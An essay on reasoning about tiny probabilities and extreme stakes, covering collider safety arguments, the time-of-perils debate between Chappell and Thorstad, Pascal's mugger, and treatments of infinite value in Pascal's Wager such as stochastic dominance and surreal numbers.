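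The paper also distinguishes mistakes in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculations. In 1954, American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, so his theory was inadequate however carefully he calculated.

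### Particle colliders

Some people feared that two colliders, the RHIC at Brookhaven in the United States and the LHC near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. One fear was that collisions at the RHIC could produce a clump of "strange matter" that would convert all the matter it touched into more strange matter. Physicists had a good general answer to such fears. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, often at higher energies, and the Moon and the stars have survived.

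In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues used such reasoning to put the risk of a strange-matter disaster below 2 in a billion per year of running the RHIC. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. That is more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

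The argument had a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if such disasters have destroyed nearly all planets like Earth, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² per year, a much lower limit than the original one. The episode shows that experts can miss a gap in an argument about the end of the world, but also that a gap in the argument for safety need not mean danger, so P(X|not A) may be very small.

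Ord and his co-authors calculate what that probability would have to be for the LHC. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, the probability of disaster would have to stay below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and his co-authors call it overly bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, though they stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

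A defender of the collider could find much of that further argument in Giddings and Mangano's 2008 safety analysis. They argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. Even if they didn't decay, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those made by a collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays are harmless, and current physics makes that unlikely. If they did lose their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed stars astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Ord and colleagues praise this structure but didn't want the report to settle the matter. The collider has since run without destroying the Earth, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is limited evidence that it was safe.

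### How a credence can get very small

If an argument for safety fails, the colleague falls back on roughly what she would have thought without it. An argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed can therefore lower her credence in catastrophe by at most a factor of about a thousand. If she would otherwise have said one in a thousand, one such argument can bring her to one in a million, but not to one in a billion.

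She can get close with two arguments. If they are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Multiplying by one in a thousand gives one in a billion, and adding the scientists' own one in a billion gives a total of about two in a billion. The 100-life measure breaks even at 12.5 in a billion, so she may then decline it. Further arguments cannot eliminate doubt about arguments, but they can shrink it as far as the decision requires, which answers the complaint that such doubt can never go away. Independence is difficult to achieve, since two teams that rely on the same theory will both be wrong if the theory is wrong.

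The scientists may also have overestimated the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall very little and rise a great deal. Allowing for error in both directions could therefore raise it substantially, whereas an estimate of 10 per cent would barely change.

Some tiny credences need no such effort. A person may be confident that her lottery ticket has one chance in ten million, even though she could be wrong about how the lottery works. Somebody may have rigged it, but she has no reason to think they rigged it in favor of her ticket, so its chance stays about the same if her model is wrong. Ord and colleagues say something similar about dropping a pencil. It might somehow destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do it.

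A tiny credence is easy to justify for one outcome among a great many equally plausible ones. It is harder to justify for an outcome with a known mechanism, such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic, when the only reason for the low credence is an argument that the mechanism won't operate.

The paper could itself be mistaken, as it acknowledges. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the paper is right still raises the credence to about one in ten million, which is enough to justify the measure.

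### The time of perils

Chappell applies the same idea to whole pictures of the future in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, an October 2025 essay. Suppose a person is 99 per cent confident in the most plausible picture, which implies that little is at stake. Chappell thinks it would be a mistake for her to calculate as if that picture were true, because the other 1 per cent may contain nearly all of the expected value.

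His main example is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The philosopher David Thorstad had argued that much of the case for making such risks an overwhelming priority depends on this hypothesis. If the risk stays high, people who survive one danger will probably succumb to another before long, so surviving the first gains them little time. Thorstad found the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive.

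Some invented numbers help illustrate the dispute. In both futures below, the risk of extinction this century is 20 per cent, and somebody can remove it completely.

| | Steady risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in each later century | 20% | 2 in a million |
| Average gain from removing this century's risk | 1 century | 100,000 centuries |
| Credence | 99% | 1% |
| Contribution to the expected gain | 0.99 centuries | 1,000 centuries |

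With steady risk, humanity lasts 4 more centuries on average, or 5 if it is sure to survive this one, so removing this century's risk gains one century. With a time of perils, humanity lasts about 500,000 centuries if it gets through this one, so removing a 20 per cent risk of losing that future is worth 100,000 centuries. Although the time of perils hypothesis is almost certainly false, it accounts for 99.9 per cent of the expected gain. The two hypotheses would contribute equally only if the credence in a time of perils fell to about one in 100,000. Showing that the hypothesis is unlikely or unproven doesn't show that the credence should be that low.

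Chappell allows someone to argue that an equally weighty opposing possibility cancels the gain, or to assign the gain a vanishingly small credence if she sincerely believes the evidence warrants it. He says he dismisses some far-fetched promises by giving them such a small credence.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this way of arguing the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks the strong claims behind such large numbers are implausible to begin with, and that nobody has offered enough evidence for them. He complains that defenders respond by assigning the claims a probability such as 1 per cent and then appealing to the size of the stakes. He wants them to argue for that probability.

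One of Thorstad's reasons is that anybody can name more high-stakes possibilities. Critics of Pascal did this when they proposed gods who punish belief. Thorstad adds the "time of Carol", in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. If every such story got a probability of 1 per cent, the total would soon exceed 100 per cent, and people's decisions would depend on who had invented the most stories. The sensible response to Carol is to call her wildly implausible, but then, he argues, people have to compare the plausibility of all such claims, including the ones they like.

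He also breaks the hypothesis into parts. In the versions that yield the largest values, risk must be startlingly high now, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century. It must fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't find it obvious that this combination deserves a credence of 1 per cent, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

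Both futures in the table have the same high risk now. If we give each of the other three claims a one in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the time of perils has a credence of one in 1,000 and still contributes about a hundred times as much as steady risk. If we give each a one in 50 chance, the credence is one in 125,000 and steady risk contributes slightly more. Few people could say confidently which of these numbers is closer to the truth.

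Thorstad adds that the gambit gets weaker when people repeat it. Someone who assigns 1 per cent to a time of perils, 1 per cent to an enormous future population and 1 per cent to the moral theory that makes it decisive must assign one in a million to all three together, if they are independent. He plans to challenge the case for prioritizing the far future at many points, so that each challenge lowers its value by a few orders of magnitude.

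A commenter on Thorstad's essay gave a good example of how casually assigning a few per cent can mislead. Suppose we ask seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. A child who gives 93.3 per cent to the right answer, the 2nd, and splits the rest equally between the others gets an average power of about 9. The child errs by giving each wrong answer over 3 per cent without knowing that the evidence against it is overwhelming.

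### Who has to argue

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. His essay explained that a critic must show the probability is negligible. He used 1 per cent as an illustration for readers who already found it reasonable, and did not try to persuade anyone who started much lower. He also argued that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else, because people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible before any evidence comes in. Anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer that person an argument. Chappell also considers some of Thorstad's own assumptions extremely confident, such as that humans will not settle other star systems within two thousand years.

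He also denied that Carol and the time of perils are comparable. Another commenter explained that the story about Carol is far more specific than the time of perils, since risk could be high for a while and then low in many different ways. People also want to avoid dying in disasters and can be expected to work towards that, whereas hardly anyone wants to be ruled by Carol.

This is a fair reply to the comparison, though it doesn't establish 1 per cent. Thorstad is right that we shouldn't give a claim a substantial probability just because it is possible and important. Someone who asks others to spend money because of a time of perils owes them some reason to think it likely enough, and "you can't rule it out" isn't one. But the lack of a good argument for the claim doesn't establish a credence below one in 100,000 either. Someone who has heard no good argument either way may have no settled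 view of the probability, whereas the colleague who says "vanishingly small" claims to have one.

Neither side can avoid arguing its case by demanding solid statistics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing public risks, gives the example of the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* without large trials to draw on. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

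### Small numbers on both sides

A reader of Chappell's essay proposed a test that at first seemed to be a problem for him. Two people, here called Ann and Ben, have different credences in a time of perils: Ann's is 10 per cent and Ben's is 10⁻²⁰. Ben sounds wildly overconfident. Now suppose they are asked how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century from now, if it survives that long. Ben says one in a thousand, which sounds modest. Ann expects the danger to be long past by then, so she has to give a much smaller number, and she now seems overconfident.

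If Ben gives his answer of one in a thousand for every century, he implies that humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 centuries, and about one in 10⁴³⁴ of lasting a million. Ann's position also seemed to have a problem. Chappell suggested that she could also say one in a thousand for the 50th century and have the risk halve in every century after it, but the reader pointed out that her figure for the 100th century would then be about 10⁻¹⁸.

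The reader then found a way out for her. Ann can let the risk fall as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of the century. It is then 1/50 in the 50th century, 1/51 in the 51st and one in a million in the millionth, which is hardly overconfident about a species that has already survived 999,999 centuries. The chance of getting from the start of the 50th century to the end of the *N*th is

49/50 × 50/51 × 51/52 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 49/*N*

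because every other number cancels. The chance of lasting a million centuries is therefore about one in 20,000, which is enormous next to Ben's figure. The expected number of centuries is the sum of these chances, 49/50 + 49/51 + 49/52 and so on, and this sum grows without limit. Ann can expect an enormous future without ever claiming to be nearly certain that a given century is safe.

The reader withdrew the objection to Chappell. But a risk that falls as 1/*N* is not quite the time of perils that Thorstad attacked, since it takes a million centuries, rather than a few, to reach one in a million. The example shows that a long future doesn't require a sudden drop in risk, but not that anyone alive can do much about it. Another commenter observed that a measure could prevent extinction this decade but postpone it by only a second, which would give ten billion people about 317 extra years of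 life between them. Chappell answered that in other credible scenarios, humanity is safe for a very long time once it survives the present century. So this is another disagreement about probabilities, here about how likely an action is to make a lasting difference.

### Pascal's mugger

A swindler can exploit anyone who gives weight to small probabilities of large stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, described such a case in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, retells it with numbers. A stranger in a dark alley asks Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁶ that the stranger is honest, and he values the wallet as much as one day of happy life. The stranger promises him 10¹⁸ such days in return. The expected gain is 100 days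 and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had been more suspicious, the stranger would have promised more days.

One reply is that Pascal should not have settled on a probability before he heard the promise. A liar can name any number, and keeping a larger promise would take greater powers, so the probability that the stranger will keep his promise should fall as the promise grows. It must fall at least in inverse proportion to the number of days promised, so that raising the offer does not raise its expected value. If it fell only with the square root of the number of days, a promise a million times larger would be a thousand times less likely to be kept, and its expected value would still be a thousand times higher. Chappell is inclined to dismiss muggers along these lines.

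A credence this small may be dogmatic in practice, in that no evidence could overcome it. Suppose that the stranger promises 10¹⁰⁰ days and Pascal's credence in his honesty starts at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, as low as the suspicion about the two-headed coin. If the stranger opened a door in the sky and led Pascal through it, Pascal should still think it far more likely that he was dreaming or had been drugged.

He could reply that the door is good evidence of strange powers but poor evidence that the stranger will use them to deliver exactly 10¹⁰⁰ days. Most people will be content to let him ignore muggers for that reason. The rule is more worrying if it also covers the human future. Someone who starts at 10⁻³⁰ for any claim that her actions could affect 10³⁰ people would need about 100 bits of evidence to reach even odds, more than any ordinary scientific study could provide. Chappell doesn't apply the rule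 there because he finds a long future much more credible than a mugger's claim, but that judgment doesn't come from the rule itself.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek tries to distinguish "outlandish" possibilities from ones that are merely very unlikely. He compares two offers made in return for his pocket change. In one, a man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second, even if their expected values were equal. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits what he already believes about the world, whereas successful magic would force him to throw out his best understanding of it.

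Kaczmarek first defined the outlandish only by how much a person would have to revise her picture of the world, but he found a counterexample. Suppose a device in someone's garage would destroy the world if one theory of physics is true and do nothing if its rival is, and she is torn between the two. Judged by the rival theory, the disaster is outlandish, but she clearly shouldn't switch the device on. So Kaczmarek counts a possibility as outlandish only if it requires models that together get a tiny share of her credence. This is sensible, but it means she must already know which models deserve a tiny credence. The definition also doesn't help the colleague at the malaria charity, because an asteroid impact requires no new physics.

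### Misjudging tiny probabilities

People who rely on very small credences also have to be able to tell them apart. Russell imagines that the alley has two equally common kinds of mugger. On Pascal's evidence, one kind has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell which kind he has met, so whatever he guesses, the average chance of honesty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

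Each mugger asks for Pascal's probability estimate and then offers just enough to make handing over the wallet seem worth 1.5 days in expectation. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. At the true average probability, that offer is worth only 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth 7,500, so he should plan to accept. Pascal should therefore refuse muggers who seem more honest and accept those who seem less honest. He rightly finds this bizarre, but it follows from the set-up, because an unusually low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

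Pascal objects that someone who knew his guesses were worthless would ignore them and stay at 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Russell therefore also considers a case in which Pascal's estimates carry some information. Pascal expects the right probability to be around 10⁻¹⁶, give or take two orders of magnitude, and his estimates typically miss it by three orders of magnitude. If he estimates 10⁻¹², he should plan to divide the expected value of the offer by 225. That protects him from a mugger who offers a hundredfold return, but not a thousandfold one. If he estimates 10⁻²⁰, he should multiply the expected value by about 1,500.

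Even someone whose estimate of a tiny probability is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low will overestimate it on average. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle value. Russell thinks this could matter to donors who compare malaria nets with a speculative project that might help far more people. They have a reason to discount the speculative project if it looks surprisingly good, but whatever fixed discount they apply, a large enough promised benefit will outweigh it.

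Real people's estimates may be much less stable than those of Russell's Pascal. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

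| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute changed the wording and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from each. People who have just read about lightning and presidents may pick large numbers in any format. They may also misread the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes think 1 in 700 is a higher risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Experienced forecasters might be steadier than the public, as an employee of the institute expected, but the follow-up didn't test them.

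The institute suspects that attention also affects people's estimates. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, it writes that people usually treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance of happening, but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them. If that is right, the same person could answer "basically zero" and "5 per cent" on the same day, and neither answer would be good evidence of a considered credence.

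The difference between the two formats is vast, but some decisions don't depend on it. With 8 billion people alive, a 5 per cent risk of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 15 million amounts to 533. The measure that would cause 100 deaths is worth taking in both cases.

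## Infinite stakes

The 100-life measure has a break-even point, but Pascal's Wager doesn't, because any credence above zero gives an infinite reward an infinite expected value.

Hájek and Jackson illustrate the difference between finite and infinite stakes with a dial that sets the probability of winning a prize. A person chooses between a sure dollar and a gamble that pays the prize with that probability and nothing otherwise. If the prize is a million dollars and she values money at face value, the gamble is worth one dollar to her when the dial is at one in a million, so she is indifferent. Standard decision theory assumes that there is always such a setting. But if the prize is infinitely good, she prefers the gamble at every setting above zero and the dollar at zero, so no setting makes her indifferent. The usual axioms rule out infinite values for this reason, and Richard Jeffrey held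 that Pascal's Wager lies outside the scope of the theory.

Someone who does allow infinite values, and who wants to keep her dollar, has only one setting left.

### Wanting the credence to be zero

Infinite stakes give people a much stronger motive for assigning zero than any finite catastrophe does, but that motive may not justify the credence. Jackson's *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism* distinguishes epistemic reasons for a belief, which bear on whether it is true, from pragmatic ones, which bear on the believer's goals or well-being. Believing that you are cleverer than average may raise your self-esteem, but that is no evidence that you are. Similarly, an agnostic who would rather not reorganize her life around a remote chance of heaven has a reason to wish the chance were zero, but this gives her no evidence about heaven.

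Critics of Pascal often say that it is irrational to believe in God for the sake of a reward. By the same reasoning, they can't assign God a credence of zero for the sake of avoiding Pascal's conclusion. If payoffs could justify credences, they would support Pascal's side. As long as an agnostic's credence is above zero, her own calculation gives wagering an infinite expected value, so persuading herself to assign zero and living a secular life would look infinitely bad.

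A more careful defense draws on Jackson's view that some evidence permits more than one attitude, as when two reasonable jurors disagree about the same case. On this view, a person may choose among the permitted attitudes for practical reasons. Jackson uses this to defend belief in God, but an atheist could use it to defend assigning zero probability to God's existence. That defense works only if the evidence already permits complete certainty that God does not exist. A strict atheist who has shown that the concept of God is incoherent may have such evidence, but then she doesn't need a practical reason to assign zero.

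If anyone can take a person's wallet by saying the word "infinite", something has surely gone wrong, and somebody might count that as evidence against the premises. But it doesn't show that the nonzero credence is the premise to give up. The calculation also assumes that people should maximize expected value and that infinity multiplies in this simple way, and there are separate grounds for suspecting the arithmetic.

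### Mixed strategies

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants Pascal all his premises and argues that his conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. If wagering has an infinite expected value and not wagering has a finite one, the toss is worth

(½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite value) = ∞

If the reward for wagering for God is infinite, someone who wagers only if she wins next week's lottery has the same expected utility as someone who wagers outright. The same is true of wagering only if she sees a meteor pass through the side of a mountain and come out intact. Hájek calls these plans mixed strategies.

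Even without a coin toss, a person who ignores Pascal and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up wagering for God, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. Hájek thinks the same is true of someone who practices devil worship to avoid belief. Regularity, Pascal's handiest defense of the premise that God's probability is above zero, makes the problem worse because it also rules out certainty that one will never wager for God. Every act therefore has the same infinite expectation, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another. Since practical reasoning is obviously of some use, Hájek concludes that decision theory can't use infinite values in this naive way.

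If every act has infinite expected value, the calculation no longer favors wagering, which removes the original motive for assigning zero. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem called "Pascal's Revenge", in which a critic rejects Pascal's premises but allows a tiny chance that they are all true. Multiplying that chance by infinity gives all of her acts infinite expected value too. This creates a worse motive for assigning zero, because it seems that only someone who is certain that Pascal was wrong can still use expected value to make everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch.

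George Schlesinger replies that when several options have an infinite expectation, a person should choose the one most likely to win the prize. This principle is hard to dispute. Hájek and Jackson cite an example in which someone can have either a 0.9 chance or a 0.1 chance of an infinite good, and nobody would be indifferent between them. Under the principle, outright wagering beats the coin toss, and the coin toss beats the beer. Hájek answers that Pascal never stated this principle, so the original argument is still invalid. That is true, but it matters mainly for assessing Pascal's own argument, since a defender of the wager can add the principle.

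Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, gives a different reply. Suppose the coin lands tails. The person is now back where she started, so if tossing the coin was rational before, it is rational again. She keeps tossing until it lands heads, which it will do sooner or later with probability 1, and then she wagers for God. As the Stanford entry reports, Robertson found a way around this. Let her roll a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then 16, 25 and so on, and wager for God only if she rolls a 1. The probability that she never does is

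3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25 × … = 1/2

so she has an even chance of escaping forever. Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealized person could finish all these rolls in an instant and would then have to start again. They proved that with uncountably many opportunities she would be certain to wager eventually. They admit that nobody could physically roll dice that often. Schlesinger's principle gets the same result with much less machinery.

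### Rival gods

The principle also helps answer a much older objection. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. If several gods each offer an infinite reward to their own followers, wagering for any of them has infinite expected value, so the table gives no reason to prefer Pascal's god. Under the tie-breaker, a person should follow whichever god she considers most likely.

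She then has to say which one that is. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis, and that people should prefer simple hypotheses here, as scientists do when several theories fit the data. James Cargile imagined a separate god for every real number, each of whom loves contemplating that number above all else. There are as many of these gods as there are points on a line, so most must get a credence of zero, as do most of the points where the dart could land. Actual religions are harder to dismiss. James Franklin says that only Catholicism and atheism were live options for the Parisians Pascal was addressing, but Paul Saka points out that they knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the pagan religions of Greece and Rome.

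Whatever she decides, she has admitted that the evidence matters. The Wager was supposed to work for anyone whose credence in God is above zero, regardless of the evidence, but it no longer does once people have to compare gods.

If gods might punish as well as reward, expected values can be undefined. Suppose a coin sends a person to an infinitely good heaven if it lands heads and an infinitely bad hell if it lands tails. The expected value is half of infinity minus half of infinity, or ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. It can't be zero, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity, and subtracting infinity from both sides would then give 1 = 0. The expected value is still undefined if the coin is biased, so it can't rank a coin with a 90 per cent chance of heaven above one with a 90 per cent chance of hell, even though the first is plainly better.

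### The angry God

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) gives a case that still has a clear answer. A person has to choose between two options with the following payoff probabilities.

| Payoff | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| +∞ | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Both options carry some chance of an infinitely good outcome and some chance of an infinitely bad one, so neither has an expected value. But the only difference between them is that option 2 moves eight percentage points of probability from the worst outcome to the best one.

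Tarsney's rule for such cases is stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible payoff, its probability of doing at least that well is at least as high as the other's, and for some payoff it is higher. Applying the rule means adding up each option's probabilities from the best payoff downwards.

| Probability of a payoff at least as good as | Option 1 | Option 2 |
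|---|---|---|
| +∞ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| −∞ | 1 | 1 |

Option 2 is better in the first two rows and equal in the third, so it dominates. The rule requires ranking the payoffs but not multiplying them by probabilities, so it still works when a payoff is infinite. It also explains Schlesinger's principle in the simple cases, because a 0.1 chance of heaven dominates a 0.01 chance if the alternative to heaven is the same.

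Hardly any decision theorist thinks it is rational to choose a dominated option. Tarsney makes the more controversial claim that rationality requires nothing more than avoiding such options. Suppose Pascal can have 10 for certain, or he can wager and get 9 with probability 0.99 and infinity with probability 0.01. The sure thing gives him a better chance of getting at least 10, and the wager gives him a better chance of infinity, so neither dominates. On Tarsney's view, he may choose either. An agnostic could therefore decline a wager that required some sacrifice without assigning God a credence of zero, but she would have to accept one that required no sacrifice.

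Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to replace expected value with a rule that gives no verdict whenever neither option dominates. Such a rule doesn't even require someone to prefer a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 0.51 chance of saving 10. Sempere would instead keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail, but this helps the agnostic less. If expected values "fail" only when they are undefined, the backup settles the angry God case but doesn't apply to the costly wager, since infinity is still more than 10.

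Tarsney answers the example about lives by pointing out that people who care about the total value in the world are very unsure how much of it there is apart from anything they do. Once they include this uncertainty, a sure gain no longer guarantees any particular total, and the riskier option may give a better chance of reaching any given total. This restores most of the ordinary advice about maximizing expected value.

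It also determines how much the agnostic must give up for a chance of heaven. Suppose her credences about the background total form a bell-like curve (a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1,000), so that half her credence lies within about 700 units of the middle. Tarsney calculates that a 0.01 chance of infinity then dominates any sure gain up to slightly more than 10 units. For a chance of one in a million, his formula gives about a thousandth of a unit. She must still give up something for any chance of heaven, but less as the chance shrinks, so the size of her credence matters, as it did not in Pascal's calculation. The exact amount depends on the curve, though, and few people could say what theirs is.

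### Surreal values

Another approach is to keep expected value but replace ∞ with infinite numbers that follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) uses the surreal numbers, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which include the real numbers, infinite numbers and infinitesimals. If ω is a surreal number larger than every whole number, then ω + 1 is larger than ω, half of ω is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

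Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is now worth only about half as much as wagering. In the angry God case, if heaven is worth ω and hell −ω, the expected values are

Option 1: −0.09ω + 8.1 + 0.01ω = −0.08ω + 8.1

Option 2: −0.01ω + 8.1 + 0.09ω = 0.08ω + 8.1

so option 2 wins, as it should. Even the dial works again, as long as it can stop at infinitesimal settings. At 1/ω, a gamble on a prize of ω is worth exactly one dollar.

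Chen and Rubio apply this to a person who takes three gods seriously. Zeus rewards his followers and damns everyone else. Athena rewards everyone. Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else, including people who worship him.

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
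| Follow no god | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

If her credences in the four columns are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is worth 0.3ω + 50 and following Zeus only 0.1ω + 50. All of these sums were undefined with the old symbol. Chen and Rubio conclude that the Wager makes mathematical sense but that evidence still matters, because the best choice depends on how likely each god is.

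Hájek objects that surreal values don't fit Pascal's idea of heaven. Pascal said that adding one to infinity changes nothing, and Hájek takes him to mean that salvation is the best thing there could be. But if salvation is worth ω, something worth ω + 1 would be better. Chen and Rubio doubt that it was ever reasonable to think that salvation plus an apple is no better than salvation. The mismatch matters little to anyone less concerned with Pascal's theology.

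Surreal values make it possible to compare infinite prospects with one another, but an ordinary chance of an infinite good still outweighs any finite good. Chen and Rubio imagine a woman called Theresa whose credence is 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, each of whom offers an afterlife worth ω. Following Odin has an expected value 0.2ω higher than following Ra, so no amount of money could persuade her to switch. Even if her credences differed by only one in a trillion, the difference in expected value would be ω divided by a trillion, which is more than all the money in the world.

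In another version of the example, Apollo's reward for atheists is a higher order of infinity than anything Zeus offers. Atheism then has the higher expected value, even though the person considers Zeus five times as likely as Apollo. She could avoid this result by lowering her credence in Apollo to an infinitesimal, but atheism's expected value would then depend on which infinitesimal she picks.

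| Credence | Multiplied by ω | Multiplied by ω² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | infinite | infinite |
| 1/ω | 1 | ω |
| 1/ω² | 1/ω | 1 |

With a credence of 1/ω, a heaven worth ω adds as much to the expected value as a single dollar. But a heaven worth ω² makes the expected value infinite again at the same credence. An infinitesimal credence therefore protects against infinite offers only up to a certain size, just as a tiny ordinary credence does against finite offers.

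It is also hard to see how anyone would arrive at an infinitesimal credence. Chen and Rubio describe Blaise, who owns a ticket to salvation and won't sell it at any price. After seeing a lot of evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it for a finite sum but wouldn't give it away, and they infer that his credence that it is real has become infinitesimal. But his credence started out ordinary, and ordinary evidence can't reduce an ordinary credence to an infinitesimal or raise an infinitesimal credence back to an ordinary one. An agnostic who picks 1/ω because it makes the product of credence and stakes a comfortable size is in the same position as someone who picks zero for that reason.

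### An infinite universe

Nick Bostrom argued in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that infinite stakes are a problem for ordinary choices, not only for people who worry about heaven. Cosmologists take seriously the possibility that space is infinite, with stars and planets scattered throughout it much as they are here. Such a universe would very likely contain infinitely many people, and therefore infinite happiness and infinite misery. A doctor who saves a child adds a finite amount of value to the total, and adding a finite amount to infinity leaves it the same. If an act is good only because it increases the total, saving the child does no good. Bostrom called this problem infinitarian paralysis.

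The colleague at the malaria charity may reply that the universe is probably finite. Bostrom answers that if she gives an infinite universe any credence above zero, the expected total is infinite or undefined whatever she does. She would have to be certain that the universe is finite, which he considers unreasonable, especially since he takes the cosmological evidence to favor an infinite one. A credence of zero looks even worse here than it did for asteroids, because she would be claiming certainty about the size of space in order to keep distributing bed nets, and nobody thought her reasons for distributing them depended on that.

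She might argue, as some strict finitists do, that nothing can be actually infinite. This resembles the strict atheist's argument about the stone and has the same weakness. If she allows even a small chance that she is wrong, she has to include the possibility of an infinite universe in her calculation again.

The better reply is that her choice doesn't affect the distant galaxies, so she can leave them out of the comparison without denying that they exist, and the child's life counts in full. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) defend a version of this reply in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. They argue that there are reasonable ways to extend the idea of summing value to infinite worlds, and that many of these let people who can affect only a finite part of the universe reason as if only that part existed.

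This deals with the doctor's case but not with every case. Tarsney and Wilkinson admit that there are improbable physical scenarios in which people's actions would have infinite predictable effects on the far future. In those scenarios the choice affects the infinite part itself, so nobody can cancel it from both sides. They regard the problem as unsolved. It is also Pascal's problem, since even a very small credence in such a scenario would outweigh all finite considerations.

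### When the stakes are only enormous

A defender of the Wager may not need an infinite value, because a large enough finite one can also outweigh other considerations. Hájek and Jackson note that Pascal had a finite number of readers, so there was a lowest probability among those who gave God's existence a probability above zero. Suppose it was one in a trillion, and a religious life would deprive each of these readers of the equivalent of 100 happy days. Wagering would then be worthwhile for all of them if heaven were worth more than 100 trillion happy days.

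But if heaven has a fixed, finite value, a reader who gives it a one in a trillion chance could also lower her credence to one in a quadrillion, which would make the wager a bad deal without requiring her to be certain of anything. The motive for assigning zero is therefore much weaker when the stakes are finite. A person who wants to ignore human extinction needs only a small enough probability and a reason to believe it.

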